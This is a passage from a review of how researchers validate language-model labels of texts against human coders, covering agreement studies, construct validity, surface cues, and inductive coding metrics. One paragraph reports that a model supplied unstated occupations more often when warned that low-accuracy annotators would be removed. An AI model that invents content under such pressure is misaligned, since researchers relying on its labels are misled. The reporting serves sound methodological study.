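In a later version of the study, Guerdan and colleagues compared eight models on 11 rating tasks, collecting both forced choices and sets of acceptable labels from each model. The models resolved uncertain cases very differently, with estimated β ranging from 0.1 to 0.53 on the fluency of summaries. The existing human data contained only forced choices, so the researchers simulated the sets of labels that people would have accepted, using a range of values for β. Measures based on forced choices picked the wrong model more often as β rose. The experiment shows how validation can fail, but finding out how often it does would require measuring β for real coders.

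That may not take much work, since 100 texts rated both ways were enough in the simulations to choose models almost as well as with complete data. Where possible, Guerdan and colleagues would avoid the problem by adding a clearly defined "maybe" option. Their method works only for a fixed set of options, and marking every reasonable label may take raters more effort.

### Fourteen political science studies

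Nakamura and colleagues provide the broadest evidence for treating people and models as fellow annotators. They took one yes-or-no concept from each of 14 published studies, including moral rhetoric, negative campaigning and gun control. They chose one concept, the framing of climate change as a security issue, as a hard case because it is specialised and probably rare in the models' training data. For each concept, three human coders and 13 models used the same codebook to label 100 randomly drawn texts. The models ranged from Mistral 7B (released in 2024) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026).

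They divided the tasks by how well the three people agreed. The panel disagreement in the table is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of models that answered yes. It is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly.

| | Seven easier tasks | Seven harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha among the three people | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between people and each model except Mistral 7B | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
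| Panel disagreement where people were unanimous | 0.075 | 0.085 |
| Panel disagreement where people split | 0.250 | 0.239 |

On the easier tasks, some models agreed with the human coders about as well as the humans agreed with each other, while others did somewhat worse. On the harder tasks, every model except Mistral 7B did at least as well as the humans. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that people and recent models are "observationally equivalent" as coders, meaning that their patterns of agreement don't distinguish them.

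#### Whether the same texts divide people and models

Equal agreement would be less impressive if the models failed on texts that people found easy. To check for this, Nakamura and colleagues excluded one person at a time and called a text clear if the other two agreed and ambiguous if they didn't. On the easier tasks, the models matched the excluded person on about 89% of clear texts and 66% of ambiguous ones. On the harder tasks, the figures were 81% and 65%.

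A person would have done only slightly better than the models on the clear texts. The agreement rates for the 14 studies imply that the excluded person matched the other two on about 92% of clear texts in the easier tasks and 81% in the harder ones. On an ambiguous text, the excluded person must agree with one of the other two, so is always in the majority. The models therefore matched the two-to-one majority about two thirds of the time.

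Panel disagreement also rose on texts that divided people, from 0.075 to 0.250 on the easier tasks, which supports using it to find difficult texts. However, a score of 0.250 is close to that of a text on which 11 models agree and two dissent, while a two-to-one split among people scores 0.44 on the same measure. The gap is partly because these texts were selected for dividing the people. Still, a researcher who reviewed only texts that divided the models evenly would miss many that divide human readers.

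Experts also disagreed more on the texts that divided the models. Five political scientists with relevant expertise coded texts on climate security or fiscal policy, using the same codebooks. For each subject, they received the ten texts on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. Agreement between experts fell from 93% on the first group to 60% on the second, and agreement between experts and models fell from 90% to 56%. The sample is small, but the results suggest that more expertise would not have settled most of the contested cases, and that the models had not collectively misapplied the codebook where they agreed.

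#### The crowd workers

Nakamura and colleagues also recruited 165 crowd workers and assigned each to one study or to a revised version of one codebook. Each worker coded 20 texts, half easy for the models and half contested. Disagreement among the workers was 0.14 higher on the contested texts, and 0.10 higher on texts that had split the three human coders. So the same kinds of text tended to be difficult for the models, the human coders and the crowd workers.

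In the two studies that the experts checked, crowd workers matched the three coders on 66% of labels for the texts that were easy for the models, while the models matched them on 96%. Many datasets use crowd labels as the reference, so a model's disagreements with those labels can be a poor measure of its errors.

#### A clearer codebook

If unclear rules cause much of the disagreement, better rules should reduce it for people and models alike. Nakamura and colleagues tested this on advice to American presidents during Cold War crises, in which coders looked for discussion of an adversary's domestic politics. The revised codebook defined the concept more clearly, listed what to include and exclude, and explained how to code mixed cases. Alpha among the three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Several models reached an alpha between 0.54 and 0.64 with the people, although Mistral 7B and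 another small model did worse with the longer instructions.

The people may have improved partly because they wrote the new rules themselves and then coded the same texts again. That can't explain why the models improved, or why the clearer codebook also helped crowd workers, who each saw only one version. But this was a single task, and rules written with 100 particular texts in mind may work less well on new ones.

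Nakamura and colleagues therefore recommend spending human effort mainly on the codebook. Researchers first code a small random sample by hand and revise unclear rules. They then run several models on more texts, read the ones on which the models disagree, and revise again until clearer instructions no longer help. Repeated runs of one model can also reveal ambiguity, with varying success. Researchers should drop any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with each other. This requires labels from several people on the same texts, so the models' own evidence doesn't replace human coding even in this approach.

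### How much the human comparison can support

The three human coders were the researchers themselves, all PhD students in political science. They had no training for the individual tasks, no practice round and no discussion of difficult cases. This kept the comparison with the models fair but lowered the standard the models had to meet. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more. The results show how people and models compare when both have only the written codebook.

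Each study used only 100 texts, so the results for single tasks are also imprecise. On emotive rhetoric, the three people were unanimous on just 30 texts, and their alpha was −0.02. Saying that a model equals people on that task means little, because the people's labels had almost no reliability.

The codebooks are another weakness. Most of the original studies had no published codebook, so the researchers used GPT-5.5 to help write new ones from the articles, and checked them. GPT-5.5 was also one of the models tested, and models may be better at following instructions written in their own style.

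To address this concern, Nakamura and colleagues repeated the work on three datasets with detailed codebooks written by other researchers. On nostalgia in political texts, the original coders agreed with each other at an average alpha of 0.56, and GPT-5.5 agreed with them at 0.54. On types of political violence in Pakistan, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 matched the original labels better (0.64 and 0.67) than the three PhD students did (0.46). The Pakistan dataset dates from 2015, so the models may have seen some of its labels in training, but the results generally support the main finding.

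A model's measured accuracy can depend on which human coders it is compared with. In Imamovic and colleagues' study of TED talks, the student coders agreed poorly with each other, while the models' labels agreed most with those of a trained linguist. A researcher who had compared the models only with the students might have blamed the models for disagreements caused by the students' mistakes.

#### Equal agreement can hide a biased model

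Even with excellent coders, equal agreement wouldn't show that a model is safe to use. Suppose three people each label 80% of speeches correctly and make their mistakes independently and at random. Any two of them then agree on 68% of speeches:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

A model that is right 80% of the time also agrees with each person on 68% of speeches, no matter which speeches it gets wrong. If the speeches are split evenly between two parties, all the model's mistakes could be false positives in one party's speeches. It would then wrongly find moral rhetoric in 40% of that party's speeches and in none of the other's. Its agreement rates would still match those of a fourth human coder, but using its labels would badly bias a comparison between the parties.

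The evidence that the same texts are hard for both people and models makes such an extreme case unlikely. Smaller biases are still possible, and in tests by Baumann and colleagues, even close agreement with human labels did not prevent wrong conclusions. Anyone comparing groups would still need to check whether the model's departures from the human labels favour one group.

People and models can also share a misreading. If three coders and 13 models all make the same mistake on a text, they agree perfectly, so comparing their labels can't expose the mistake.

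### Bounds for ambiguous texts

Some texts will remain ambiguous under any usable codebook. Forcing them all into one category can produce a precise estimate that depends on an arbitrary rule. Nakamura and colleagues instead calculate the lowest and highest estimates that the ambiguous texts allow. For a yes-or-no label, they get the lower bound by counting all of these texts as no and the upper bound by counting them all as yes.

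Suppose a researcher has 1,000 speeches, of which 150 are ambiguous. Of the other 850, 255 contain moral rhetoric. The bounds are

lower bound = 255 / 1,000 = 25.5%

upper bound = (255 + 150) / 1,000 = 40.5%

The true share lies between the bounds if the labels on the clear speeches are correct. If all the annotators misread a speech in the same way, this condition would fail, but the bounds would not widen. Nakamura and colleagues relax the condition in an extension of the method.

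Reading every speech to find the ambiguous ones would defeat the purpose of using a model, so Nakamura and colleagues use disagreement among a panel of models as a first guess and correct it with a random sample. Say the models disagree on 120 of 1,000 speeches, which marks 12% as ambiguous. The researcher reads a random 200 and judges 30 of them ambiguous (15%), while the models had marked only 24 of those 200 (12%). The models' share was 3 percentage points too low in the sample, so the corrected share for all the speeches is 12 + 3, or 15%. Other researchers apply the same kind of correction to the labels, but here the person decides only whether a speech has more than one defensible reading. Nakamura and colleagues advise marking doubtful speeches as ambiguous, because missing an ambiguous speech can make the bounds too narrow, while marking a clear one as ambiguous only makes them wider.

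The bounds are as wide as the share of ambiguous texts, and collecting more texts doesn't narrow them. In the 14 studies, the three people disagreed on 23 of the 100 texts for moral rhetoric and on 70 for emotive rhetoric. If every disagreement counted as ambiguity, the bounds would be 23 and 70 percentage points wide. Some disagreements were surely careless mistakes, so the real widths may be smaller, but even a 40-point range would be of little use. In a 2026 working paper, Bisbee and Spirling also address what researchers should do when human labels are no longer the gold standard. Nakamura and colleagues argue that their bounds can be more informative than bounds of that general kind because theirs use evidence about which texts are in doubt.

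Comparisons between groups are harder still. Suppose the bounds for one party's speeches are 25.5% and 40.5%, and those for another party's are 15.5% and 30.5%. The difference between the parties could be anywhere from −5 to +25 points. It is 10 points if the ambiguous speeches of both parties all count as no, or if they all count as yes. The wide range comes from allowing ambiguous speeches to count as yes for one party and no for the other. A researcher could prevent this by applying one rule to both parties, but would need to check that the coders, human or model, follow it regardless of who is speaking.

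## The view that agreement does not show the concept was measured

Repeated runs of a model and several human coders can all give a text the same label because they react to the same misleading feature. Manuel Pita, a researcher at Universidade Lusófona in Lisbon, therefore argues in *Correct codes for the wrong reasons* that agreement is evidence of reliability only. It doesn't establish construct validity, meaning that the label measures the theoretical concept it stands for. Pita takes his standard from the psychologist Samuel Messick, who listed six aspects of construct validity in 1995. One requires evidence that the process behind a score is the one the theory describes.

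### How a surface cue can produce the right label

Pita's main example is care, one of the basic moral concerns in moral foundations theory, alongside others such as fairness, loyalty and authority. A text expresses care if it meets four conditions:

- It presents a being that can feel as suffering.
- Its author treats the suffering as morally relevant.
- Its author takes a stance towards the suffering.
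- The concern is care, as distinct from fairness, loyalty or authority.

Words such as "harm" and "suffering" often occur in texts that express care, but a clinical report of an injury can use them without taking a moral stance.

Suppose a model labels a text as expressing care whenever the text mentions suffering. If 95 of 100 charity appeals that mention suffering also express care, the model labels 95% of them correctly. If only 2 of 100 hospital reports that mention suffering express care, it mislabels 98% of them, and testing it on the appeals would not have revealed this.

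How the model chooses its labels matters less to someone who studies only charity appeals. A random human-coded sample of the appeals would reveal the model's error rate, and the usual statistical corrections would work whatever cue it used. Pita objects that such corrections can't reveal that a model measures the wrong concept, which is a problem mainly when the human labels contain the same mistake or when a researcher reuses a tested model on a new kind of text.

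There is good evidence that language models can learn such cues. Pita cites a 2019 experiment by McCoy and colleagues on models trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another. They tended to predict that it did when the two sentences shared most of their words. On sentences designed to make this rule fail, their accuracy fell below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing and 97% for experts. The models were small by current standards, and the task involved no social theory. The experiment shows that the problem can occur, but not how often it affects interpretive labels today.

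### Errors that reverse with the prompt

Pita's evidence on authority, the moral concern with obedience, legitimate power and respect for tradition, is closer to the tasks of social scientists. In one study, GPT-4 answered a separate yes-or-no question about each moral concern and found only about 15% of the comments that people had labelled as authority. In another, it chose the concerns that applied from a list of them all. It used the authority label far too often, and only 13% to 19% of those labels were right.

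Other differences between the two studies may have contributed to this reversal, so a comparison on a single set of texts is more convincing. In one such comparison, a model used the authority label 96% more often than people did when the prompt had no worked examples. With examples, it used the label 38% less often. Labels for care stayed stable under similar changes.

Anglin, Milan and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models*, also found that prompt wording matters more for concepts that require more inference. They tested over a thousand prompts on psychological texts. Compared with an ineffective prompt, the best one improved agreement with human labels by up to 22% for gratitude and up to 65% for a more theoretical concept. They recommend choosing the prompt that best matches trusted human labels and then testing it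 on separate texts. They regard this agreement as basic evidence of validity, though not a complete test. Pita would reply that the best prompt may only have led the model to label a closer correlate of the concept.

The reversals on authority show that a researcher without human labels would have no good way to choose between the prompts. They don't show that a model with good agreement is measuring the wrong thing, because they appeared as poor agreement with human coders.

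### Testing each part of a concept

Pita's remedy, grain calibration, makes the route to a label visible:

1. The researcher splits the concept into yes-or-no questions that a model can answer from the text. For care, these ask whether the text refers to suffering, whether a being's welfare is at stake, and whether the writer takes a stance.
2. The model answers each question separately and quotes the words that support its answer.
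3. A stated rule combines the answers into a label.
4. The researcher compares the results with human labels and the theory, revises the questions and repeats the process.

The paper that introduced the method contained no new data. Pita (2026), in *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments*, then tested it on authority with this rule:

authority = (D and (A₁ or A₂)) or A₃

Here D means that the text refers to someone in authority or to the social order. A₁ is a stance on obedience, deference or order, A₂ is a judgement of a power-holder's conduct, fitness or legitimacy, and A₃ is a stance on hierarchy, tradition or order as values. A comment that calls a president unfit for office counts because it meets D and A₂, but one that only names the president doesn't count because it meets only D.

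Each model labelled 748 Reddit comments twice, once with the whole codebook in a single prompt and once with the separate questions and the rule. Pita calls the difference between the two F1 scores the recovery gap. A gap near zero means the questions perform about as well as the single prompt. Another model had translated the comments from English into European Portuguese.

| Model | Language of comments | F1, whole codebook | F1, separate questions | Gap |
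|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | English | 0.737 | 0.737 | 0.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Portuguese | 0.753 | 0.725 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | English | 0.697 | 0.643 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Portuguese | 0.770 | 0.649 | 0.12 |
| AMALIA-9B | Portuguese | 0.711 | 0.359 | 0.35 |

AMALIA-9B is a small Portuguese-language model funded by Portugal. Pita concludes that the theory accounts for only about half of its performance on authority, and that shortcuts probably account for the rest. In an exploratory check, he had Claude Fable 5 examine 46 comments that AMALIA had labelled as authority but no human coder had. Claude attributed 36 of these errors to shortcuts, such as reacting to moral outrage or to the mere presence of an authority figure.

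But AMALIA's labels were not very good. Half of the comments express authority according to the human labels, so answering yes every time would give an F1 of 0.67. AMALIA's labels scored only slightly better, at 0.711, so they are a poor example of correct labels given for the wrong reasons.

AMALIA may also be bad at answering the questions separately, which would produce a large gap even if it had not relied on shortcuts with the whole codebook. When asked separately, it found an authority or the social order in only 18% of the comments in the main test, although this should be one of the easier questions.

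A small gap is also hard to interpret. Pita acknowledges that it doesn't prove the single prompt follows the theory, only that the model can perform as well using a method that does. He had also refined the English prompts over seven rounds against human labels from the same source, and the Portuguese comments are translations of the English ones, so GPT-OSS-120B's success did not come from a test on new material.

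The remedy's inventor has tested it on only one concept and one collection of comments. Even so, it lets a reader see which answer led to a wrong label and check the quotation behind it. Such checks are necessary because in more than half of the comments that AMALIA got wrong, the quotations supported its answers only partly or not at all, and some did not appear in the text.

### Five runs that agreed almost perfectly

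Repeated runs are the easiest check for a researcher without human labels. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, show how little a researcher can learn from them. The study used submissions to the European Commission's public consultation on regulating AI. For 348 of these, the submitter had also answered survey questions about AI safety, rights and the need for AI systems to be explainable.

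Qwen3.5, a large open-weight model, scored each submission from 0 to 5 on the same three subjects. The intraclass correlation across five runs was between 0.994 and 0.996, where 1 means the scores agreed perfectly.

The researchers then compared the model's scores with the survey answers. Convergent evidence would be a high correlation between two measures of the same subject. Discriminant evidence would be a lower correlation between measures of different subjects. They found little of either:

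| Model's score | Survey: safety | Survey: rights | Survey: explainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| Rights | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Explainability | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

The rights score was almost as closely related to answers about explainability as to answers about rights. A revised prompt included examples, a detailed scale and an instruction to predict the survey answers, but the correlations for matching subjects still ranged only from 0.05 to 0.16.

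These results don't show that the model misread the submissions. Under the original prompt, the model judged whether a text talks about safety risks, while survey respondents reported how concerned they were. Respondents also wrote their public submissions for regulators and other audiences. Business associations expressed more concern in their submissions than in their survey answers, and public authorities expressed less. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina don't treat the survey as the truth. No human coders scored the submissions, so a careful reader might have matched the survey just as poorly.

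The study does show that the scores were poor substitutes for the survey answers, and that near-perfect agreement between runs did not reveal this. The scores may still be useful for measuring emphasis in public documents, but that claim would need its own evidence.

### Labels that a program can predict without the concept

Agreement with human labels can also be less impressive than it looks. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simple programs could predict which of two AI-written answers a dataset marks as better. The programs used only surface features, such as length, punctuation and formatting, and had no information about whether an answer was correct or helpful.

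The programs reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels, where guessing would give 50%. The corresponding kappas run from 0.10 to 0.35. Chen and colleagues describe this as a result for five public datasets, but it covers only four, because the fifth has ratings of single answers and no comparable figure. The programs had learned from other labels in the same dataset, and they did much worse in the two cases where the researchers could test them on a different one.

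If a program that ignores the concept can match 67% of the labels, a model's matching 67% is no evidence that it understands the concept. The 67% result concerns only preferences between AI answers, so it doesn't show that surface features explain most social science labels.

These cues are hard to remove. RewardBench, one of the datasets, limited the length of the preferred answers so that a preference for long answers would not score well. As a result, always choosing the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time.

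A researcher could run a similar check without human coding by training a simple program to predict the model's labels from text length and punctuation. Accurate predictions would be a warning that the labels might reflect these surface features instead of the concept, but they would not prove a mistake, because a surface feature can be related to the concept. A longer answer, for instance, may be better because it is more complete.

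### Other kinds of evidence

Social scientists rarely test for more than agreement. Desai and colleagues screened 2,143 papers from eight leading journals and found 27 that used language models to measure social concepts, in 50 tasks. The papers reported no validation for eight tasks. Of the other 42, 28 had only one kind of validation, and nearly all included a comparison with another measurement of the same concept.

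The quality of those comparisons varied. One used 50 human-coded posts from a collection of 68,000. In eight tasks, researchers compared the model with a ready-made tool, such as a program that counts emotional words. In six of those eight, they had not checked whether the tool worked on their own task. Another paper measured four concepts but validated only the most important one.

Desai and colleagues illustrate the alternatives with an imagined study that labels survey answers by how safe residents feel in their neighbourhood. The table adapts their example.

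| Kind of evidence | What the researcher would check | Does it need human labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the share of residents who feel unsafe look plausible? | No |
| Convergent | Do the labels match another sound measure of perceived safety? | Usually |
| Predictive | Do residents feel less safe where street lamps are broken? | No, but it needs outside data |
| Hypothesis-based | Are perceived safety and social cohesion related as theory predicts? | No, but it needs outside data and a credible theory |
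| Discriminant | Does the model exclude complaints that aren't about safety? | It needs texts with known labels, or data on a different concept |
| Content | Do the labels cover crime, traffic and every other part of the definition? | Usually, for each part |

Predictive and hypothesis-based evidence are the most promising for someone with no human labels, because they can compare the model with something outside it. Desai and colleagues also count it as predictive evidence when a model's explanations fit its answers, but that check uses only the model's own output, and a model that has misunderstood the question can still explain its answers consistently.

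Even outside data can support the wrong interpretation. A model that labels any negative remark about a neighbourhood as a safety concern might also find more concern where street lamps are broken. Hypothesis-based evidence has a further weakness when the study is supposed to test that same hypothesis. ChatGPT's codes of the Rohingya interviews showed a false difference between parents of sons and parents of daughters, and a researcher who expected that difference could have taken it as proof that the labels were valid. Neither kind of evidence shows how many labels are wrong.

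#### Texts with known labels

Discriminant evidence can rule out some of these mistakes. A researcher could write complaints about noise or ugly buildings and check that the model doesn't label them as concerns about safety. *When the Text Is Silent* applied this approach at scale, using texts that name a famous person but give no clue to their occupation. One said only that Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a vegetable garden.

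When a text named a famous person without stating an occupation, GPT-5.6 Luna supplied that person's occupation 17% of the time, but it never did so when the same text had a made-up name. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always answered correctly that they could not determine the occupation. When a text stated a different occupation from the famous person's, all three models followed the text, so a test with only contradictory texts would have missed the problem.

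GPT-5.6 Luna made the mistake more often, in about 26% of texts, when the prompt warned that annotators with low accuracy would be removed. Replacing the name with a placeholder eliminated the mistake. The researchers did not need human codings for any of these findings, because they had written the texts and knew what information each contained.

Such tests are harder to construct for subtler concepts. Chen and colleagues had a model edit scientific claims. Some edits were meant to change only the style, and others to make the claim go further beyond its evidence, for example by removing "may" or extending a result from one river basin to all of them. Three people checked the edits and confirmed only 246 of the 288 that were meant to change the claim. They also found that most of an early batch of style edits had changed the meaning, because the model had added phrases such as "as is well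 known".

The researchers used the confirmed edits to test seven models on judging whether a claim went too far. On average, the models kept their verdict after 94.5% of the stylistic edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. The best, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict after 56% of the edits that mattered. The test didn't include the leading models, which may do better. But it shows why stable answers can be misleading, since a model that ignores the concept altogether will also give stable answers. A researcher who rewords texts to test a model should include some changes that ought to alter the label.

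#### Asking the model for its definition

Another inexpensive check is to ask the model what the concept means. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) compared models' explanations of toxicity and similar concepts with the official definitions in five datasets. Models whose explanations were closer to the official definition tended to label more accurately.

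A poor explanation of a concept is therefore a useful warning, but a good one is weaker evidence, because a model can explain a concept correctly and still fail to apply it.

### The reply that human coders use shortcuts too

A person's reasoning is hardly easier to inspect than a model's. If researchers had to show that every label came from the process the theory describes, much human coding would fail too. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) reports that people interviewed about their annotation projects did not mention checking discriminant validity, and that projects rarely consider content validity. It also cites work from 2020 that found no annotation guidelines for a third of datasets.

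People seem to rely on surface cues too. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, human votes were the labels easiest to predict from surface features. The researchers suggest that people may prefer answers partly for their length. *When the Text Is Silent* warns that a human coder who recognises a famous name may supply the occupation from memory, just as a model might. Pita himself cites a speed-dating study in which people and ChatGPT appeared to rely on the same misleading cue.

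Researchers also can't observe the true value of most social concepts, as *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* points out, so they have no independent standard for judging either people or models. This is a good reason not to hold models to a standard that people don't have to meet. It also supports Pita's central claim, because if people and models can rely on the same shortcut, agreement between them is weaker evidence that either has measured the concept.

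However, the reply is a problem for Pita's own test, because the recovery gap uses human labels as the standard. Suppose the coders labeled every angry comment about a politician "authority". A model that did the same when given the whole codebook would score well. If it then answered the separate questions correctly, the rule would reject that label for some of the comments, and the model's score would fall. The gap would suggest that the model had used a shortcut, but the shortcut would have scored well because the coders had used it too.

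In *Correct codes for the wrong reasons*, Pita hypothesizes that disagreement concentrated on the essential questions could expose a fault in the human coding. This hypothesis would require independent evidence that the model's answers to those questions are right.

Desai and colleagues point out that human coders can develop a shared understanding of a concept through training and discussion. When a prompt leaves the concept undefined, the model's interpretation comes from an unknown mixture of its training data, and nobody can trace it to a particular theory or group of people. So even when a model agrees with people, the researcher still has to decide what the concept includes before any of these tests can show whether the model, or a person, has measured it.

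## Labels drawn from the texts themselves, with no codebook

In inductive coding, also called open coding, researchers read the texts without deciding in advance which concepts to look for. They write a short label, called a code, for each passage that seems to matter, and later group the codes into broader themes. *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* (Parfenova, Marfurt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an interviewee who said, "Well since it's in a smartphone, it's usually always with me." The coders called this "Mobility", but someone else might have chosen "Convenience" or "Dependence".

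Nobody can write an answer key beforehand, because the categories don't exist until someone has read the texts. The researcher has to judge both the list of categories and the sorting of texts into them. The sorting is easier to check, since a finished list works as a codebook. *In your own words* (2026) used software to find themes in survey answers about race, gender and sexual orientation, then compared a model's labels with human ones on 100 answers for each of 24 randomly chosen themes. The researchers also found that reading answers by hand could turn up themes the software had missed.

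### Why kappa does not apply

Kappa assumes that two coders choose from the same labels. *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (Martinez Montes, Feldt and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a person and a language model each wrote their own. Asked how their company promotes diversity, a software engineer answered, "They don't. If they do, it's invisible to me." One coder labelled this "Perception on diversity, equity and inclusion", and the other labelled it "Not perceiving DEI initiatives".

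The labels have much in common, but kappa would count them as a mismatch. If two coders never use the same label, their observed agreement is 0. Their expected chance agreement is also 0, because coders can agree by chance only on a label they both use. Kappa is then (0 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 0, even if the coders sorted the texts into identical groups and only named the groups differently.

The adjusted Rand index avoids the problem with names. For each pair of texts, it checks whether both coders put the two in the same group or both kept them apart, then corrects for chance agreement. But two groupings can differ without either being wrong. Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026), who describe *Calliope*, a Google system that sorts large collections of texts into topics, give the example of film reviews. If the dataset's labels record whether each review is positive, a researcher who groups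 the reviews by genre will score badly, however good the grouping is.

Lists also differ in how finely they divide the material. *Position* (2025) points out that one theme from a model may correspond to several human themes, while other human themes have no counterpart. In *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026), the model produced fewer and much larger themes than a human analyst did. Without a key, there is no correct number of themes to compare either list with.

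Some studies report kappa anyway, after someone has done the matching. In *LLM-in-the-loop* (2023), a person and a model first agreed on a codebook, and all the coders used it for the final round. Kappa then shows whether the codebook is clear, but not whether other readers would have come up with the same categories. *Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics* (2025) ran three models six times each on one interview and calculated kappa for every pair of a model's runs. Those kappas also depend on which themes from different runs are counted as the same, and at best they measure reliability.

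### Comparing each coder with a team

Chen, Lotsos and colleagues (2024), in *A Computational Method for Measuring "Open Codes" in Qualitative Analysis*, replace the answer key with the combined work of several coders, human or machine. The method first merges their codes into one list:

1. It pools all the codes and combines those with identical labels.
2. It merges labels with nearly the same meaning, such as "User Feedback" and "Feedback from User", using text embeddings.
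3. A language model writes a definition for each code from its label and the passages it was applied to. The method then merges codes whose labels and definitions are very similar.
4. It repeats the third step with a looser threshold until nothing more can be merged.

It then compares each coder with the merged list. Suppose the list has ten codes, and coder A found six of them, including two that nobody else found. Ignoring the weights that the method adds, the four measures work like this:

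- Coverage is the share of the merged list that the coder found, here 6 out of 10, or 60%.
- Overlap is the share of the other coders' codes that this coder also found. Without A, the list has eight codes, and A found four of them, so overlap is 50%.
- Novelty measures how much the coder found that nobody else did, here two codes.
- Divergence measures how differently the coder's codes are spread across the list compared with everyone else's. It is 0 if the spreads are identical.

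The actual formulas give more weight to codes that several coders found, and they adjust for coders who produce a great many codes.

In a revised version of the paper, Chen and colleagues tested the method on 127 online messages between teachers and the designers of a physics learning program. Four people and four versions of a model coded the messages. The pooled list had about 1,500 codes after the first step, 1,400 after the third and 860 after the fourth, so its size depends heavily on how similar two codes must be before they merge. The ranking of coders was more stable, and the top five stayed the same throughout.

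The researchers then sabotaged one of the machine coders by giving it an unrelated conversation to code. Its divergence rose from 64.9% to 75.7%, and its coverage and overlap fell, as they should with a fault like this. But its overlap was still 15.6%, even though it had never seen the real messages. Some of the overlap between coders may therefore come from codes that anyone could guess from the research question, or from the method merging codes too readily.

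When Chen and colleagues told the coder to produce far too many codes, its coverage, overlap and novelty all went up, and its divergence hardly changed. Anyone who treated high scores as a sign of quality would have preferred the sabotaged coder. They recommend using unusual scores only as a reason to look more closely, since high divergence can also come from a coder with a different and valuable perspective. They also acknowledge that if the whole team overlooks a theme, the merged list will lack it too, and none of the four measures will show this.

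### Scoring the codes directly

Another option is to score a set of codes without comparing it to a second set. Neeb (2026) developed the CReDS framework for this in a master's thesis, *Use of Large Language Models (LLMs) in Qualitative Analysis*. The framework rates codes on consistency, relevance, distinction and specificity. Neeb began with embedding-based similarity scores but added structured human evaluation because the scores missed differences that mattered.

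Neeb tried the CReDS framework on codes that GPT-4o-mini wrote for two social media datasets. Between 74% and 83% of the codes matched human ones in meaning, and people judged at least one of the model's codes appropriate for 65% to 95% of the texts. Neeb also used CReDS to show that the model's codes were less specific than the human ones. Researchers can use CReDS without human codes, but the evidence that it works came from datasets that had them.

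*LOGOS* (2025) scores a codebook on five qualities, including how much of the material it covers and how few codes it needs. It builds the codebook from one part of the texts and scores it on the rest. This guards against a codebook that fits only the passages it came from, although one made of generic categories might also fit the held-out texts well.

Cohen and colleagues have a model play two guessing games. In the first, it gets several conversations from one group and one from elsewhere, and has to find the odd one out. In the second, it reads some conversations and picks the description of the group they came from. Like rebuilding a text from its label, the second game tests whether a description is informative enough to be matched to its texts. Success at either game shows that a group is distinct, but not that the distinction is interesting, since a model could do well at both with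 complaints grouped by length.

These scores are also weak evidence of whether a model notices something new. *What Limits Us?* (2026) tested this on the limitations that researchers report in their own papers. A model applied an existing list of codes and could propose new ones when none fitted. It ignored new evidence in only 4.2% of cases, but in 35.2% it filed the evidence under an acceptable existing code. The paper describes this caution as safe for its purposes, but it would hide more than a third of the new material from someone who wants to discover categories.

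### Asking experts which codes they prefer

In a blind preference study, human experts see two sets of codes for the same passage without knowing who wrote them, and choose the better one. Researchers can run blind comparisons with a fixed codebook too, but without one, the experts also judge the categories and how well they are worded.

Martinez Montes and colleagues used 15 interviews about software engineers' well-being that two researchers had coded for an earlier study. Four experts each compared the human codes with a model's on 24 passages. One expert rejected both sets for one passage, which left 95 choices. The experts chose the model's codes in 58 of them (61%).

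That figure depends a lot on one person:

| Expert | Chose the model | Chose the human coders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 3 |
| 2 | 15 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 14 |
| 4 | 13 | 11 |

Without the first expert, the model's share falls to 38 out of 72, or 53%. Most of the experts preferred the model on 12 passages, the human coders on 6, and neither on the other 6. If there were no real preference, a split at least as lopsided as 12 to 6 would occur about one time in four. The result is stronger evidence that the model's codes were competitive with the human coders' than that they were better.

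The comparison was also not quite even, because the researchers had revised the model's prompt through eight versions, partly by testing its output against the human codes, and the prompt included a description of excellent coding. They suggest that the experts may have been responding to polish, since the human codes were often longer and less uniform than the model's concise, tidy ones.

In a second round, the experts scored some of the model's codes from 1 to 4 on eight criteria. The model did best (3.21) at explaining why it had chosen a passage and worst (2.59) at balancing surface meaning with latent meaning, which a speaker implies without stating. The low score may be partly due to the prompt, which called for coding surface meaning. The experts also warned that a persuasive explanation could make a weak code seem better than it was, which makes the high score less reassuring.

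Experts can prefer codes that are less similar to a reference. Parfenova and colleagues had three experts write codes for 15 sentences, then rate each other's codes, those of six small models, and a consensus code that an earlier group had agreed on. Some models' codes were closer to the consensus than the experts' codes were but got lower ratings, while human codes that differed from it often got higher ones. Scoring models by their similarity to the consensus would therefore have given higher scores to codes that these experts liked less.

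Using models as judges is cheaper. In *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026), models rated sets of categories that they and other models had created for software engineering. The researchers found no significant sign that a model favoured its own work, but they caution that the models' ratings may differ from human experts' ratings.

### Planting categories in synthetic texts

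A planted-truth test supplies known answers when no human codings exist. Researchers choose some categories, produce texts that belong to them, and check whether a system can recover the categories from the texts alone.

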